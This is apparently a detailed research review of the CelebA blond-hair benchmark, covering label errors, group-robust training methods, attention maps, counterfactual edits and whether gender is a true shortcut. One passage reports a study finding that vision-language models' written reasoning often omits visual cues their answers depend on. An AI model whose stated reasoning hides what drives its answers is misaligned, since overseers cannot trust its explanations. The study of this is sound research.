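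| Method | No added errors | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

Group DRO loses 22 points when 10% of the labels are wrong, and the group sizes help explain why. Flipping 10% of the labels marks about 6,690 non-blond men in the training set as blond and leaves about 1,250 blond men correctly labeled. If the groups follow the flipped labels, about 84% of the men marked blond are not blond, and Group DRO trains hardest on this group. AFR has a similar problem with individual images, since many of the images its first network misclassifies now have wrong labels.

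KNN-RAD, which was designed for noisy labels, corrects each label using images with similar features before it retrains the last layer. POTER, the new method in the paper, weights training images by their features rather than their losses. It compares them with validation images that have the same hair label, most of which come from the rare groups, and gives more weight to training images with similar features. Each weight is proportional to exp(−*f*/τ), where *f* is high for images that fit the validation set poorly and τ controls how unequal the weights are. An image of a dark-haired man wrongly labeled blond probably has features unlike those of the blond men in the validation set, so it gets little weight.

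The researchers also flipped labels only among blond men. At the highest rate of 60%, about 830 of the 1,387 blond men would be relabeled "non-blond" and join nearly 67,000 other men. KNN-RAD scored 79.4% with 10% of the labels flipped but 63.7% with 60% flipped, probably because many of the images most similar to a blond man now had the wrong label too. POTER still scored 84.8% at the highest rate. No dark-haired man was relabeled blond, so the remaining blond labels are as reliable as before, but there are far fewer of them.

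*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a similar benefit from using a small, carefully labelled set to choose weights. Its method gave almost no weight to mislabelled images from minority groups, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the held-out data were wrong. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the small set used to choose the weights.

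In CelebA, that small set is usually the validation set, which has 182 blond men. These experiments treat its labels as correct, although the same company labeled the whole dataset. If the company's annotators regularly marked some light brown hair as blond, the validation set would contain the same mistakes, and a method like POTER would give more weight to training images that repeat them. The experiments are therefore a better test of resistance to new, random errors than to errors already in the dataset.

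Label errors matter more in small samples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* trains on 800 CelebA images, eight of which show blond men, and chooses settings using a validation set with two more. It warns that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate. A single wrong label would affect an eighth of the blond men in the training set, or half of those in the validation set.

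### Correcting the labels

Wu and colleagues have released their corrected labels for the mouth-open attribute. To produce them, they labelled a first set of images by hand, trained several classifiers on different parts of it and ran those on the rest. Where the classifiers agreed, the researchers checked a sample and accepted the labels if few enough were wrong. They labelled difficult images by hand or left them for another round. In total they labelled 60,858 images by hand, 30% of the dataset.

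They also found that some images have no correct yes-or-no answer. They removed 166 as unusable and gave 797 a third value, "information not visible", for example when a microphone covers the mouth. A similar value would suit hair that is under a hat or in a black-and-white photograph. Terhörst and colleagues likewise left labels undefined in their own dataset when their classifier was not confident enough. Leaving uncertain blond-hair labels undefined would keep borderline cases out of the score, but it would also make the test easier because only clear cases would remain.

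Checking the blond-hair benchmark would take less work than checking the mouth-open labels. The test set has only 180 images marked as blond men, so a few people could check them all in an afternoon and report how many they agree on. Finding blond men mislabeled as non-blond would take longer, since they could be anywhere among the 7,535 images of men marked non-blond.

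## What a blond-hair classifier looks at

Wrong labels probably account for only part of the failure on blond men. The worst-group score only counts errors, so it cannot show whether gender causes the rest. Researchers have therefore tried to find out what in a photograph leads a network to its answer, mostly by mapping the regions that affect the answer or by editing the face until the answer changes.

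### Other reasons for missing a blond man

Suppose a network labels a man with short blond hair "not blond". It may be reacting to his face, such as a beard or the lack of make-up. It may be reacting to how little hair is visible, in which case it would also mislabel a blond woman with cropped hair. Or it may require strong evidence of blond hair in every image, because blond images are rare in training, and short or slightly dark hair may not provide enough. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each implies a different remedy.

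| What causes the error | What should correct it |
|---|---|
| Gendered facial features | Making the face look like a woman's and leaving the hair alone |
| Hair length or visible hair area | Lengthening the hair and leaving the face alone |
| Too little evidence of blond hair | Lightening the hair, or training on a larger share of blond people |

Several properties of hair correlate with the blond label. According to the counts in *Decompose-and-Compose*, 46% of the blond images show wavy hair, compared with 29% of the non-blond ones. Much of this difference may come from gender, since women in CelebA have wavy hair more often than men. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found hidden biases in CelebA involving hair length and visible hair area.

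Having too few photographs of blond men to learn from (1,387) is a weaker explanation. When Idrissi and colleagues cut every group to that size, their networks still scored 85.6% on the worst group. It may matter more that blond men are rare compared with the other groups.

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* warns that a classifier can fail on part of a dataset for reasons other than hidden bias, such as scarce examples, a different mix of labels or label errors. Its algorithm looks for a split of the training images such that a network trained on one part fails on the other. Both parts must have a similar share of blond images, and neither may be too small. Group DRO using these two parts instead of gender scored 83.3% on CelebA's worst group, compared with 41.1% for standard training. Neither method used gender labels, even to choose settings. This suggests that the images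 the network fails on share something that overlaps with gender, but the algorithm does not identify what it is. Some of the improvement may also come from class balance.

### How an attention map is made

Serianni and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 CelebA pictures with outlines of the hair, eyes, nose and other parts of each face. They then used a technique called GradCAM to map the regions that support a network's answer:

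1. Run a picture through the network and record the output of its last convolutional layer. Each channel in this layer is a coarse grid that shows where the network has detected a certain pattern.
2. Calculate how strongly the score for an attribute, such as Blond_Hair, would change with each channel.
3. Multiply each channel by that strength and add up the results to get one map.

For a yes-or-no attribute, the usual version of GradCAM shows only what supports a "yes". Serianni and colleagues used the absolute value of the score, so their maps also show what supports "not blond".

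The maps are coarse because the last layer of a ResNet-50 has a grid of only 7 by 7 cells for the 224 by 224 pixel training pictures. Each cell covers a seventh of the picture's width, so a single cell can contain both an eyebrow and a lock of hair.

To compare two maps, *A* and *B*, they rescaled each so that its values add up to 1, and then calculated

overlap = (sum of *A*_i × *B*_i) / (sum of ((*A*_i + *B*_i) / 2)²)

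where *i* runs over the cells. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no cell in common. Suppose, for example, that there are four cells and the maps are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The top of the fraction is 0.25 and the bottom is 0.375, so the overlap is 0.67, even though the maps share only half of their attention.

The researchers first tried the measure on Waterbirds, where they had an exact outline of each bird. As they raised the share of birds on a matching background from 50% to 100%, the overlap between the network's map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. The measure works well when the object and the misleading cue are in different parts of the picture. But on CelebA, they compared the maps for 17 attributes with the matching outlines and found no strong relation between overlap and worst-group accuracy.

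### Blond hair, wavy hair and the Male map

Serianni and colleagues also compared the map for each attribute with the map for Male on the same picture. The table shows the average overlap and how strongly the networks' predictions for the attribute correlate with their predictions for Male.

| Attribute | Correlation with Male | Overlap with the Male map |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
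| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Blond and wavy hair have similar correlations with Male and are in the same part of the picture, but the blond-hair map overlaps more with the Male map (0.72, against 0.65 for wavy hair). Two evenly shaded regions of equal size with these overlaps would share 56% and 48% of their combined area. The Male map is strongest around the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and slightly weaker at the nose and hair. Both hair maps have more of their weight on the hair than the Male map does, especially the blond-hair map. The main difference between the two hair maps is that the blond-hair map also has more weight around the eyes.

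The researchers considered two reasons for the difference. The first was that CelebA's labels for wavy hair are inconsistent, which could make the wavy-hair maps less informative. The networks were also less accurate on wavy hair, with an average precision of 0.80 compared with 0.96 for blond hair. The second was that the blond label and gender are both correlated with some property that CelebA does not label.

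They tested the second idea by training networks on equal-sized subsets of the data in which the correlation between the attribute and Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. For wavy hair, the overlap with the Male map shrank as the correlation weakened. Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together on a scale from −1 to 1, was about 0.78. For blond hair, it was near zero, and the overlap hardly changed. Serianni and colleagues infer that a hidden confounder might cause the overlap, since the proportions of the gender labels do not seem to.

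### Whether the maps reveal a hidden confounder

The overlap for blond hair is much closer to the lowest of CelebA's 40 attributes, 0.63 for black hair, than to the highest. Across all the attributes, a stronger correlation with Male generally goes with a larger overlap. Serianni and colleagues list wavy hair as an exception to this trend, but not blond hair, so the explanation for the difference between the two may lie with wavy hair.

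A confounder that depended only on gender would not produce the flat result either. Suppose that 80% of women and 5% of men have long hair, whatever its colour. Long hair would then appear in about 76% of the blond training images and 44% of the non-blond ones, because a larger share of the blond images show women. Weakening the correlation between gender and blond hair would therefore also weaken the correlation between long hair and blond hair. A hidden property could keep its influence only if it were correlated with the blond label within at least one gender. Visible hair area could be such a property, because annotators rarely mark a man as blond if he is bald or wearing a hat.

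But a network that relies on the amount of hair should respond to the top and sides of the head, whereas the blond-hair map differs from the wavy-hair map mainly around the eyes. The eye region contains eyebrows, whose colour is a reasonable clue to natural hair colour in both sexes, and skin, which may help a network estimate the lighting. Either could keep the overlap constant even if the network doesn't use gender. Eye make-up is another possible explanation.

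GradCAM cannot settle this, because its maps show where a network finds its evidence but not whether it uses colour, shape or texture there. Serianni and colleagues point out this limitation, using eyeglasses as an example. The Eyeglasses map overlaps heavily with the Male map, although glasses are only weakly correlated with gender. When the researchers trained networks to recognise gender using only pictures of people with glasses, the Male map shifted from the eyes to the mouth. They concluded that the networks had used different features in the same place, the glasses to recognise Eyeglasses and the eyes to recognise gender. The overlap for blond hair could have a similar cause, since hair is also useful for recognising gender.

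An average over all pictures can also hide a shortcut that a network uses only for some people. The overlap for Mustache was 0.94 in pictures of people not labelled male, but 0.82 to 0.84 in pictures of men, presumably because the networks used gender to rule out a moustache. If a network used gender to rule out blond hair, the effect might appear mainly in pictures of men, who make up a minority of the dataset.

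Group DRO, group subsampling and last-layer retraining all balance hair colour against gender, and all reach at least 85% accuracy on the worst group. These scores do not support the suggestion by Serianni and colleagues that rebalancing methods might struggle with blond hair because the bias does not come from the gender labels. The experiment with weaker correlations tracked the attention maps, so a constant overlap does not imply that accuracy on blond men also stayed constant.

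### Cutting and pasting photographs

Cutting photographs apart is another way to find out whether a network looks at the hair. *Decompose-and-Compose* starts with an attention map from a standard network and hides the least important pixels until the loss rises sharply, which leaves the part of the picture that the network seems to rely on. The method pastes this part over the rest of a picture from the other class, gives the result the label of the pasted part, and retrains the last layer on such combinations. The researchers also tried the reverse, giving each combination the label of the part that the network had ignored.

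| Part that determines the label | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The part the network attends to | 88.4% | 84.6% |
| The part the network ignores | 22.6% | 83.9% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies on the validation set. On Waterbirds, the network mostly attends to the bird, so labels taken from the ignored part of the image are usually wrong and hurt performance substantially. On CelebA, taking labels from the ignored part instead of the attended part changes the result by about one photograph of a blond man. The researchers conclude that the network attends to only some of the hair, so the ignored part contains the rest.

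This is consistent with a network that uses both hair and face, but the similar scores may have a simpler cause. For CelebA, the researchers retrained the last layer on class-balanced data, which alone can raise accuracy on blond men. They also note that the method was not designed for a misleading property of the hair itself, such as its volume. Cutting out the hair does not separate its colour from its volume.

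*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* grouped attention maps automatically to find out which strategies a network uses. The maps for the blond-hair task did not form clear clusters, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of gender as a cue.

### Editing a face until the answer changes

A counterfactual image is an edited version of a photograph that changes a classifier's answer. If a network stops calling a woman blond when her hair becomes darker, it has probably used hair colour. If it does so when her jaw becomes wider, it has used something else. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, turned this idea into a measurement:

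1. Use one network, the encoder, to compress a face into a list of numbers, and another, the decoder, to turn the numbers back into a face.
2. Calculate how the blond-hair classifier's output would change with each number.
3. Shift the numbers in the direction that lowers the output, in growing steps, until the predicted probability of blond hair has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again.
4. Show the original and edited faces to a separate gender classifier.

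The decoder is there to keep the edited picture looking like a face. Without it, tiny changes to individual pixels could alter the answer and reveal nothing about hair or gender. The researchers then calculate

relative change = (change in the male prediction) / (change in the blond prediction)

A value near 0 means that removing the evidence for blond hair barely changes the predicted gender. A negative value means that the gender classifier's prediction shifts toward male as the hair classifier's score for blond falls. As a check, the researchers made a smile classifier faulty by adding 0.3 times an eyebrow classifier's output to its score. On their example face, the relative change between smiling and arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

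For a standard blond-hair classifier, the average relative change with Male was −0.052, and for one trained with group DRO it was 0.025. The classifiers' AUC also rose from 0.91 to 0.95. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen blond person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-blond one. The researchers calculated it on blond men and non-blond women, the people for whom gender is misleading.)

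The change is in the expected direction, but both values are very small. When an edit lowered the probability of blond hair by 0.6, the probability of "male" rose by about 0.03 on average for the standard classifier and fell by about 0.015 for the other. For a standard Waterbirds classifier, the relative change measured with a water-background classifier was 0.35, about seven times that of the standard blond-hair classifier. Group DRO reduced it to 0.25.

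Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern with FLAC, a training method that makes a network's features less informative about gender. The relative change went from −0.081 without FLAC to −0.039 with a moderate setting, and AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.93. Doubling FLAC's strength moved the relative change to −0.051, but AUC was nearly the same at 0.92. The improvement in AUC therefore does not closely follow the measured use of gender.

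The small values could mean that the standard classifier mostly uses hair, or they could underestimate its use of gender. The method edits images of people classified as blond, most of whom are probably women, and removes the evidence for that classification, so it does not show why the classifier misses a blond man. A gender classifier that is already certain may also barely change its output when a woman's face becomes somewhat more masculine. Increases for some people can also cancel out decreases for others.

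The gender classifier may also be biased, a problem that Cohen and colleagues discuss in general terms. Since 94% of blond images show women, it may have learned to associate blond hair with women. Darkening the hair would then raise its male prediction even if the face stayed the same. This could explain the standard classifier's −0.052, but if the edits changed hair colour in the same way both times, it would not explain the different result after group DRO.

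Editing hair and face separately would be a more direct test. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues that used human judgments to make sets of synthetic faces that differ in only one trait, such as skin colour. A similar study of blond men could change only the hair length in one set of images and only the face in another.

*DDB* (2025) uses generated faces for training instead. It reports that long hair and wavy hair are unevenly distributed between the blond and non-blond classes, and it adds pictures of people with short, straight blond hair to correct this. It also shows generated pictures of non-blond women. A higher score after such training would not show which correlation had caused the errors, because the new pictures weaken several at once.

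### What vision-language models write about gender

Vision-language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may show which features they use. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked twelve such models whether the people in CelebA photographs were blond. They compared accuracy on images that fit the correlation between gender and blond hair (blond women and non-blond men) with accuracy on images that don't (blond men and non-blond women). Another model, GPT-4.1, then classified each piece of reasoning as relying on gender, mentioning gender without relying on it, or not mentioning it.

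| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the cue helps | 81–94% | 72–98% |
| Accuracy where the cue misleads | 76–90% | 29–90% |
| Reasoning that relies on the cue | 0–1% | 41–94% |

Eleven of the twelve models never gave gender as a reason for their answer on CelebA, and QVQ-72B did so in only 1% of cases, though many models mentioned gender in passing. On Waterbirds, all twelve often cited the background. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models state a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Using a lake to help identify a bird is sensible, but using a person's gender to decide whether they are blond is odd.

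The models may use gender without mentioning it in their reasoning, but they may also hardly use it. If a model judges hair colour from the hair, reasoning that leaves out gender is accurate. Eleven of the twelve models were 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate on images where gender helps than on the others, and one was 4 points less accurate. On Waterbirds, the corresponding advantage ranged from 7 to 64 points.

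Even the small differences on CelebA may not come from gender. The two sets contain different people, so no one can compare a model's predictions for the same hair on a man and on a woman. Non-blond women are probably harder to classify than non-blond men because more of them have brown hair, so a model that ignored gender could still do better on the first set. If the images followed the proportions of the official test set, 98% of the second set would be non-blond women, and accuracy on that set would barely reflect how well the model classifies blond men.

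Balasubramanian and colleagues did have matched pairs for a different task, judging which of two objects was closer to the camera. They could add a misleading cue, such as a thicker box around one object, and see whether a model's answer changed. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the subtler visual cues, even when the answers depended on them. So if a model's reasoning leaves out gender, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

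## Other attribute pairs and altered versions of the dataset

On the standard task, gender is hard to separate from everything else that goes with blond hair. Some researchers therefore change the task. They pair gender with another label, pair blond hair with another attribute, or select images so that the correlation has a chosen strength. They also do this because a method that works for blond hair may not work for other labels, the standard split has only one very small group, and running a large network on 162,770 images takes a lot of compute. But each change alters the class balance, the rarest group or the test set, so few of the scores are comparable with the standard ones.

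### Heavy make-up and gender

*Learning from Failure* (2020) used gender as the misleading attribute in two CelebA tasks, one predicting hair colour and the other Heavy_Makeup. It reported two averages instead of worst-group accuracy. Unbiased accuracy weights all four groups equally. Bias-conflicting accuracy covers only the groups that go against the correlation, which for make-up are men with heavy make-up and women without it.

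Make-up looked like a harder task than hair colour. Standard training reached an accuracy on bias-conflicting examples of 52.5% for hair colour and 33.8% for make-up. Group DRO raised these to 83.4% and 50.2%.

The make-up labels may explain much of this difference. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022), in *Bias Mimicking*, drew 200 pairs of images, each with one person labelled as wearing heavy make-up and one not. They divided the pairs evenly among the four possible gender combinations. Three annotators independently chose the person with heavy make-up in each pair, and on average they disagreed with CelebA's label 32.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

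Annotators should find it easier to judge which of two people wears heavy make-up than whether one person does, because a comparison needs no shared cut-off for "heavy". But the 32.3% is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because half of the pairs contained a man marked as wearing heavy make-up, and such men are extremely rare in CelebA. If the annotators disagreed mostly about these men, the labels for women could be much better than the figure suggests.

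Qraitem and colleagues examined the test set that Hong and Yang used in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*. The rare group, which matters most for a benchmark, was men with heavy make-up, and it contained only nine images. Qraitem and colleagues could not tell whether four of these showed heavy make-up, and three of the other five showed the same man. One changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by 11 percentage points. They concluded that results on the task would be unreliable and dropped it.

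Later papers have also paired Heavy_Makeup with gender. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) tests on the same official validation images as Hong and Yang, and builds its unbiased set by taking the same number of images from each group. If only nine images of men with heavy makeup are available, that set can have at most 36 images, nine from each of the four groups. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) uses the same attribute pair.

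### Smiling, black hair and age

Qraitem and colleagues replaced make-up with Smiling and Black_Hair, which they expected to have more consistent labels. In CelebA, neither attribute is linked to gender strongly enough to hurt a standard network much, so they removed images until the links were strong enough. For blond hair, they used a split in which Hong and Yang had already strengthened the link with gender. The table shows bias-conflicting accuracy.

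| Label | Standard training | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 66.3% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Black hair | 82.7% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling | 84.3% | 92.1% | 92.2% |

Standard training does much worse on blond hair than on the other two labels, but the strength of the correlation and the class balance may also differ between the tasks. Group subsampling comes within about a point of group DRO on all three. Qraitem and colleagues take this as a sign that CelebA tasks are easy enough to learn even without most of the training images. Subsampling did considerably worse on other datasets in their study.

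Researchers have also paired age with gender. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) strengthened this correlation for its main experiment, but also trained a network to tell young from old people on the unaltered dataset. Women are 39.5% of the people labelled old but 55.0% of the old people the network misclassified. Men are 31.6% of the people labelled young but 57.1% of the young people it misclassified. The network therefore misclassified old women about 1.9 times as often as old men, and young men about 2.9 times as often as young women. Age is much less strongly correlated with gender than blond hair is, with an odds ratio of 3.3 compared with 15.4 for blond hair.

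These errors look like the result of a shortcut in which the network treats men as old and women as young, but they could also come from how CelebA labels age. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) points out that the men labelled young in CelebA look much older than the women labelled young. A network that ignored gender and judged only how old people look would then call many of these men old, and it could call some women young who are labelled old. These are the same kinds of mistakes that the shortcut would produce, and using gender would help the network match the labels.

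### Other partners for blond hair

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) keeps the blond label but tests seven attributes instead of gender alone: Male, No_Beard, Heavy_Makeup, Wearing_Lipstick, Young, Pale_Skin and Big_Nose. For each attribute, it divides the images into four groups and compares a standard network's accuracy across them. It finds gaps between worst-group and average accuracy, and concludes that CelebA contains several spurious attributes.

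The network's answers are the same in every comparison, and only the grouping changes. Most blond men wear no lipstick, so a network that fails on blond men will also do poorly on blond people without lipstick, whether or not it uses lipstick as a cue. To find out which attribute affects the network's answers, researchers would have to compare people who differ in lipstick but not in gender, or train on data in which only one of the correlations has changed.

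*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) reverses the task and predicts gender, with lipstick and heavy make-up both serving as misleading attributes. A second network is trained in alternation with the classifier to find the classifier's biases. The paper's attention maps also highlighted the visible hair area, which may also be a confounder in the blond-hair task.

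### Adding a second small group

In the standard dataset, only blond men are rare. *HSFM* introduces a resampled version, CelebA*, to make non-blond women rare too and to avoid the computation needed to run CLIP on the full dataset. Its training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women. The validation and test sets have 100 images per group.

In CelebA*, gender alone predicts 98% of the training labels, and its correlation with hair colour rises from 0.31 to 0.96. The class imbalance disappears. An ideal classifier should call a man blond only if his hair is more than 50 times as likely on a blond person as on a non-blond one, which is close to the original ratio of 48. For a woman, the ratio falls from 3.1 to 0.02, so the classifier should call her blond unless her hair is more than 50 times as likely on a non-blond person. CelebA* therefore mainly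 adds a new kind of error, mistaking non-blond women for blond ones.

This fits the scores of a standard last layer on CLIP features, which had an average accuracy of 74.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 50.0%. The four test groups are the same size, so their accuracies add up to 298%. If the layer was right on 99% of each of the two groups that were large in the training data, it was right on half of each of the two small ones.

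Equal test groups make the average more informative but not the worst-group score more precise. CelebA* uses 100 test images of blond men, while the official test set has 180. At an accuracy of 81%, the standard error is 3.9 points with 100 images and 2.9 with 180.

Subsampling also limits how far researchers can change a correlation. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) lowered the correlation in CelebA, measured as *r*, from 0.8 to 0.7 and found that its networks became slightly better at rejecting unfamiliar images. It stopped at 0.7 because a lower value would have left too few images for stable training.

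### Eight attributes at 95%

Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues, in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, use CelebA to study networks that learn several tasks in sequence and may forget the earlier ones. They built two series of eight tasks, in which each task has a different label. The first series includes heavy make-up, blond hair, age, smiling and eyeglasses, and the second includes wavy hair, bangs and hats. Gender is the misleading attribute in every task.

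In each task, 95% of the training images with a given label value show the same gender. A task has 4,480 training images, split evenly by label and by gender, so it has two groups of 2,128 images and two of 112. The correlation between label and gender is 0.90 in every task, including the one for eyeglasses, which are only weakly correlated with gender in the full dataset. The test sets have 100 images per group, except for heavy make-up, for which CelebA has too few images.

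In one comparison, the researchers' own method had a worst-group accuracy of 54.4% on the first series and 36.0% on the second. DER++, an existing method for continual learning, scored 15.3% and 10.5%. A low score here can come from a shortcut, forgetting, or both. Keeping the correlation constant across labels removes one difference between them, but the scores combine eight tasks, so they do not show which labels were most vulnerable.

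### A watermark compared with gender

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares a simple misleading cue with a complex one. The simple cue is a watermark added to the lower right corner of every image, with its opacity linked to the Smiling label. The complex cue is gender, paired with the blond label. The researchers expected gender to be harder to exploit because it is made up of many simpler features.

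Each training set has only 800 images. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images with each label have the matching cue value. In the asymmetric version, only the blond label is skewed, with 392 women and eight men, while the non-blond images show 200 of each. The researchers trained a small network, ResNet-18, from random starting weights on each version and then applied several corrections, two of which appear in the table.

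| Task | Average of the four groups | Worst group | Worst group after group DRO | Worst group after CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling with watermark, symmetric | 51.3% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling with watermark, asymmetric | 59.4% | 1.0% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond with gender, symmetric | 72.7% | 38.2% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Blond with gender, asymmetric | 76.2% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 67.9% |

The uncorrected networks behaved as the researchers had expected. On the symmetric smiling task, a network that used only the watermark would average 50%, and the uncorrected network averaged 51.3%. The blond-hair networks must have relied considerably on hair.

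However, the comparison changes both the label and the cue. A network can probably learn hair colour from 800 small pictures more easily than the shape of a smile, and so would rely less on a shortcut. The researchers also expect less bias when the real feature is simple. Adding the watermark to the blond task, or linking gender to smiling in the same small dataset, would separate the two explanations. Qraitem and colleagues did link gender to smiling, and their standard network still had a bias-conflicting accuracy of 84.3%. This supports the idea that gender is a weak shortcut, although they used different training data and may have used a weaker correlation.

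Group DRO hardly helped on the blond task. In the smallest group, it raised the number of correctly classified test images by two in one comparison and four in another, out of 165. The researchers applied it to networks that already classified every training image correctly, which left almost no loss to reduce, and they had only eight training images of blond men.

CFKD, the most successful method overall, edits training images until the network's prediction changes. A second network, the oracle, then checks whether the true label has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. CFKD needs no gender labels, but the oracle, which stands in for a human expert, was trained on a version of the data with equal groups. The oracle gives CFKD information that the other methods did not have.

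Small samples can also contain new correlations by chance. When the researchers grouped the blond-hair network's attention maps, the images often clustered by background colour instead of gender. They suspect that background colour happened to correlate with the blond label in their sample.

### Which scores are comparable

The table compares the versions for which the papers give group sizes. Correlations are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the standard dataset's correlation on this scale is 0.31.

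| Version | Correlation | Smallest group, training | Smallest group, test | Comparable with standard scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard blond task | 0.31 | 1,387 | 180 | – |
| Class-balanced blond task | 0.48 | 1,387 | 180 | Partly: same test, different training set |
| CelebA* | 0.96 | 100 | 100 | No |
| Continual-learning tasks | 0.90 | 112 | 100 or fewer | No |
| Smiling with watermark, symmetric | 0.96 | 8 | 4,850 | No |
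| Blond with gender, symmetric | 0.96 | 8 | 165 | No |
| Blond with gender, asymmetric | 0.55 | 8 | 165 | No |

Scores for predicting make-up, age, smiling or black hair are not comparable with the standard blond-hair scores, because the network is predicting a different attribute. *Out of Spuriousity* keeps blond hair as the label, but only its results for blond hair paired with gender use the usual four groups.

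Even on the blond task, the averages that *Learning from Failure* and Qraitem and colleagues report are higher than worst-group accuracy. The standard network in *Just Train Twice* classified 47.2% of blond men correctly. Its unbiased accuracy would be 82.7%, and its bias-conflicting accuracy would be 71.2%, because non-blond women raise the average. The test images can also differ. Hong and Yang used the official validation set, and Qraitem and colleagues used the official test set.

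The class-balanced version is the easiest to confuse with the original because *HSFM* calls it "CelebA". Following the settings of *Decompose-and-Compose*, *HSFM* keeps 24,267 of the 138,503 non-blond training images. Its results table lists its score beside those of group DRO and *Just Train Twice*, which match the figures their original papers reported using the full training set. All three scores are measured on the same 180 images of blond men, but *HSFM* differs from the other two in training data as well as method.

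## Whether the link between gender and blond hair is a genuine shortcut

Papers that use CelebA usually assume that gender is a shortcut in the blond-hair task. Qiu and colleagues, for example, note that about 94% of the blond images show women, and conclude that trained models "rely on the gender feature to predict the hair color". The skew alone does not imply this. To be a genuine shortcut, gender should meet three conditions: it does not define the label, its link with blond hair may fail where people use the model, and the model relies on it because it is easier to learn than hair colour.

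There is a good case that CelebA contains a genuine shortcut, because the photographs are natural, the gender skew in blond hair is real among celebrities, and in several papers standard training misses half or more of the blond men. But the hair is plainly visible in most pictures, and a classifier given only a person's gender could do no better than label everyone non-blond. Gender helps mainly when the hair is ambiguous, and using it then improves accuracy on average.

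### Gender does not define blond hair

People can tell whether someone's hair is blond without knowing their gender, so CelebA clearly meets the condition about the definition. It is less clear whether CelebA meets Qiu and colleagues' stricter condition, that a spurious attribute correlates with the label but has no causal relation to it. If more women than men dye their hair blond, gender is one of the causes of blond hair.

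*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024; journal version 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used the causal definition. Most of the papers objected to a correlation for one or more of four practical reasons. The last column of the table applies these reasons to CelebA.

| Objection to the correlation | Share of papers | Gender and blond hair |
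|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 44% | Depends on the new data |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% | Applies |
| It is harmful | 28% | Gender is a protected attribute, but the stakes are low |
| A person would not use it | 18% | Unclear for borderline hair |

In their discussion of harm, Bell and Wang argue that researchers call CelebA's correlation between gender and blond hair spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute. But they think a hair-colour classifier that uses this correlation is unlikely to do much harm by reinforcing stereotypes.

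### Where the link could fail

The link between gender and hair colour is almost the same in the official test set as in the training set, so the worst-group score is a proxy for performance on data where that link differs. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify the new data to which a model should generalise. Every correlation fails in some imaginable population, so defining a shortcut as a correlation that fails on new data means little until someone specifies what the model will be used for.

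The standard network in *Just Train Twice* would do well on photographs of men only, even though gender cannot distinguish any of the people in them. It classified 47.2% of blond men and 99.3% of non-blond men correctly, which gives an accuracy of 98.1% over all the men in the test set. Answering "not blond" every time would give 97.7%.

The network would fail badly only if many more of the men were blond. Changing the proportion of men in the photographs would not be enough. If half the men were blond, and they looked like the men in CelebA, the network's accuracy would fall to about 73%. This could happen with photographs from a country where blond hair is common among men, so the link can fail in realistic conditions.

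### Whether gender is easier to learn than hair colour

Researchers disagree about how easy gender is to learn. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes CelebA as having one easy-to-learn spurious feature, while *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* calls gender arguably the most complex of the misleading cues it tested.

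In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In artificial data with two features, networks with non-linear layers often relied more on the more available feature even when it was less predictive, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was more predictive.

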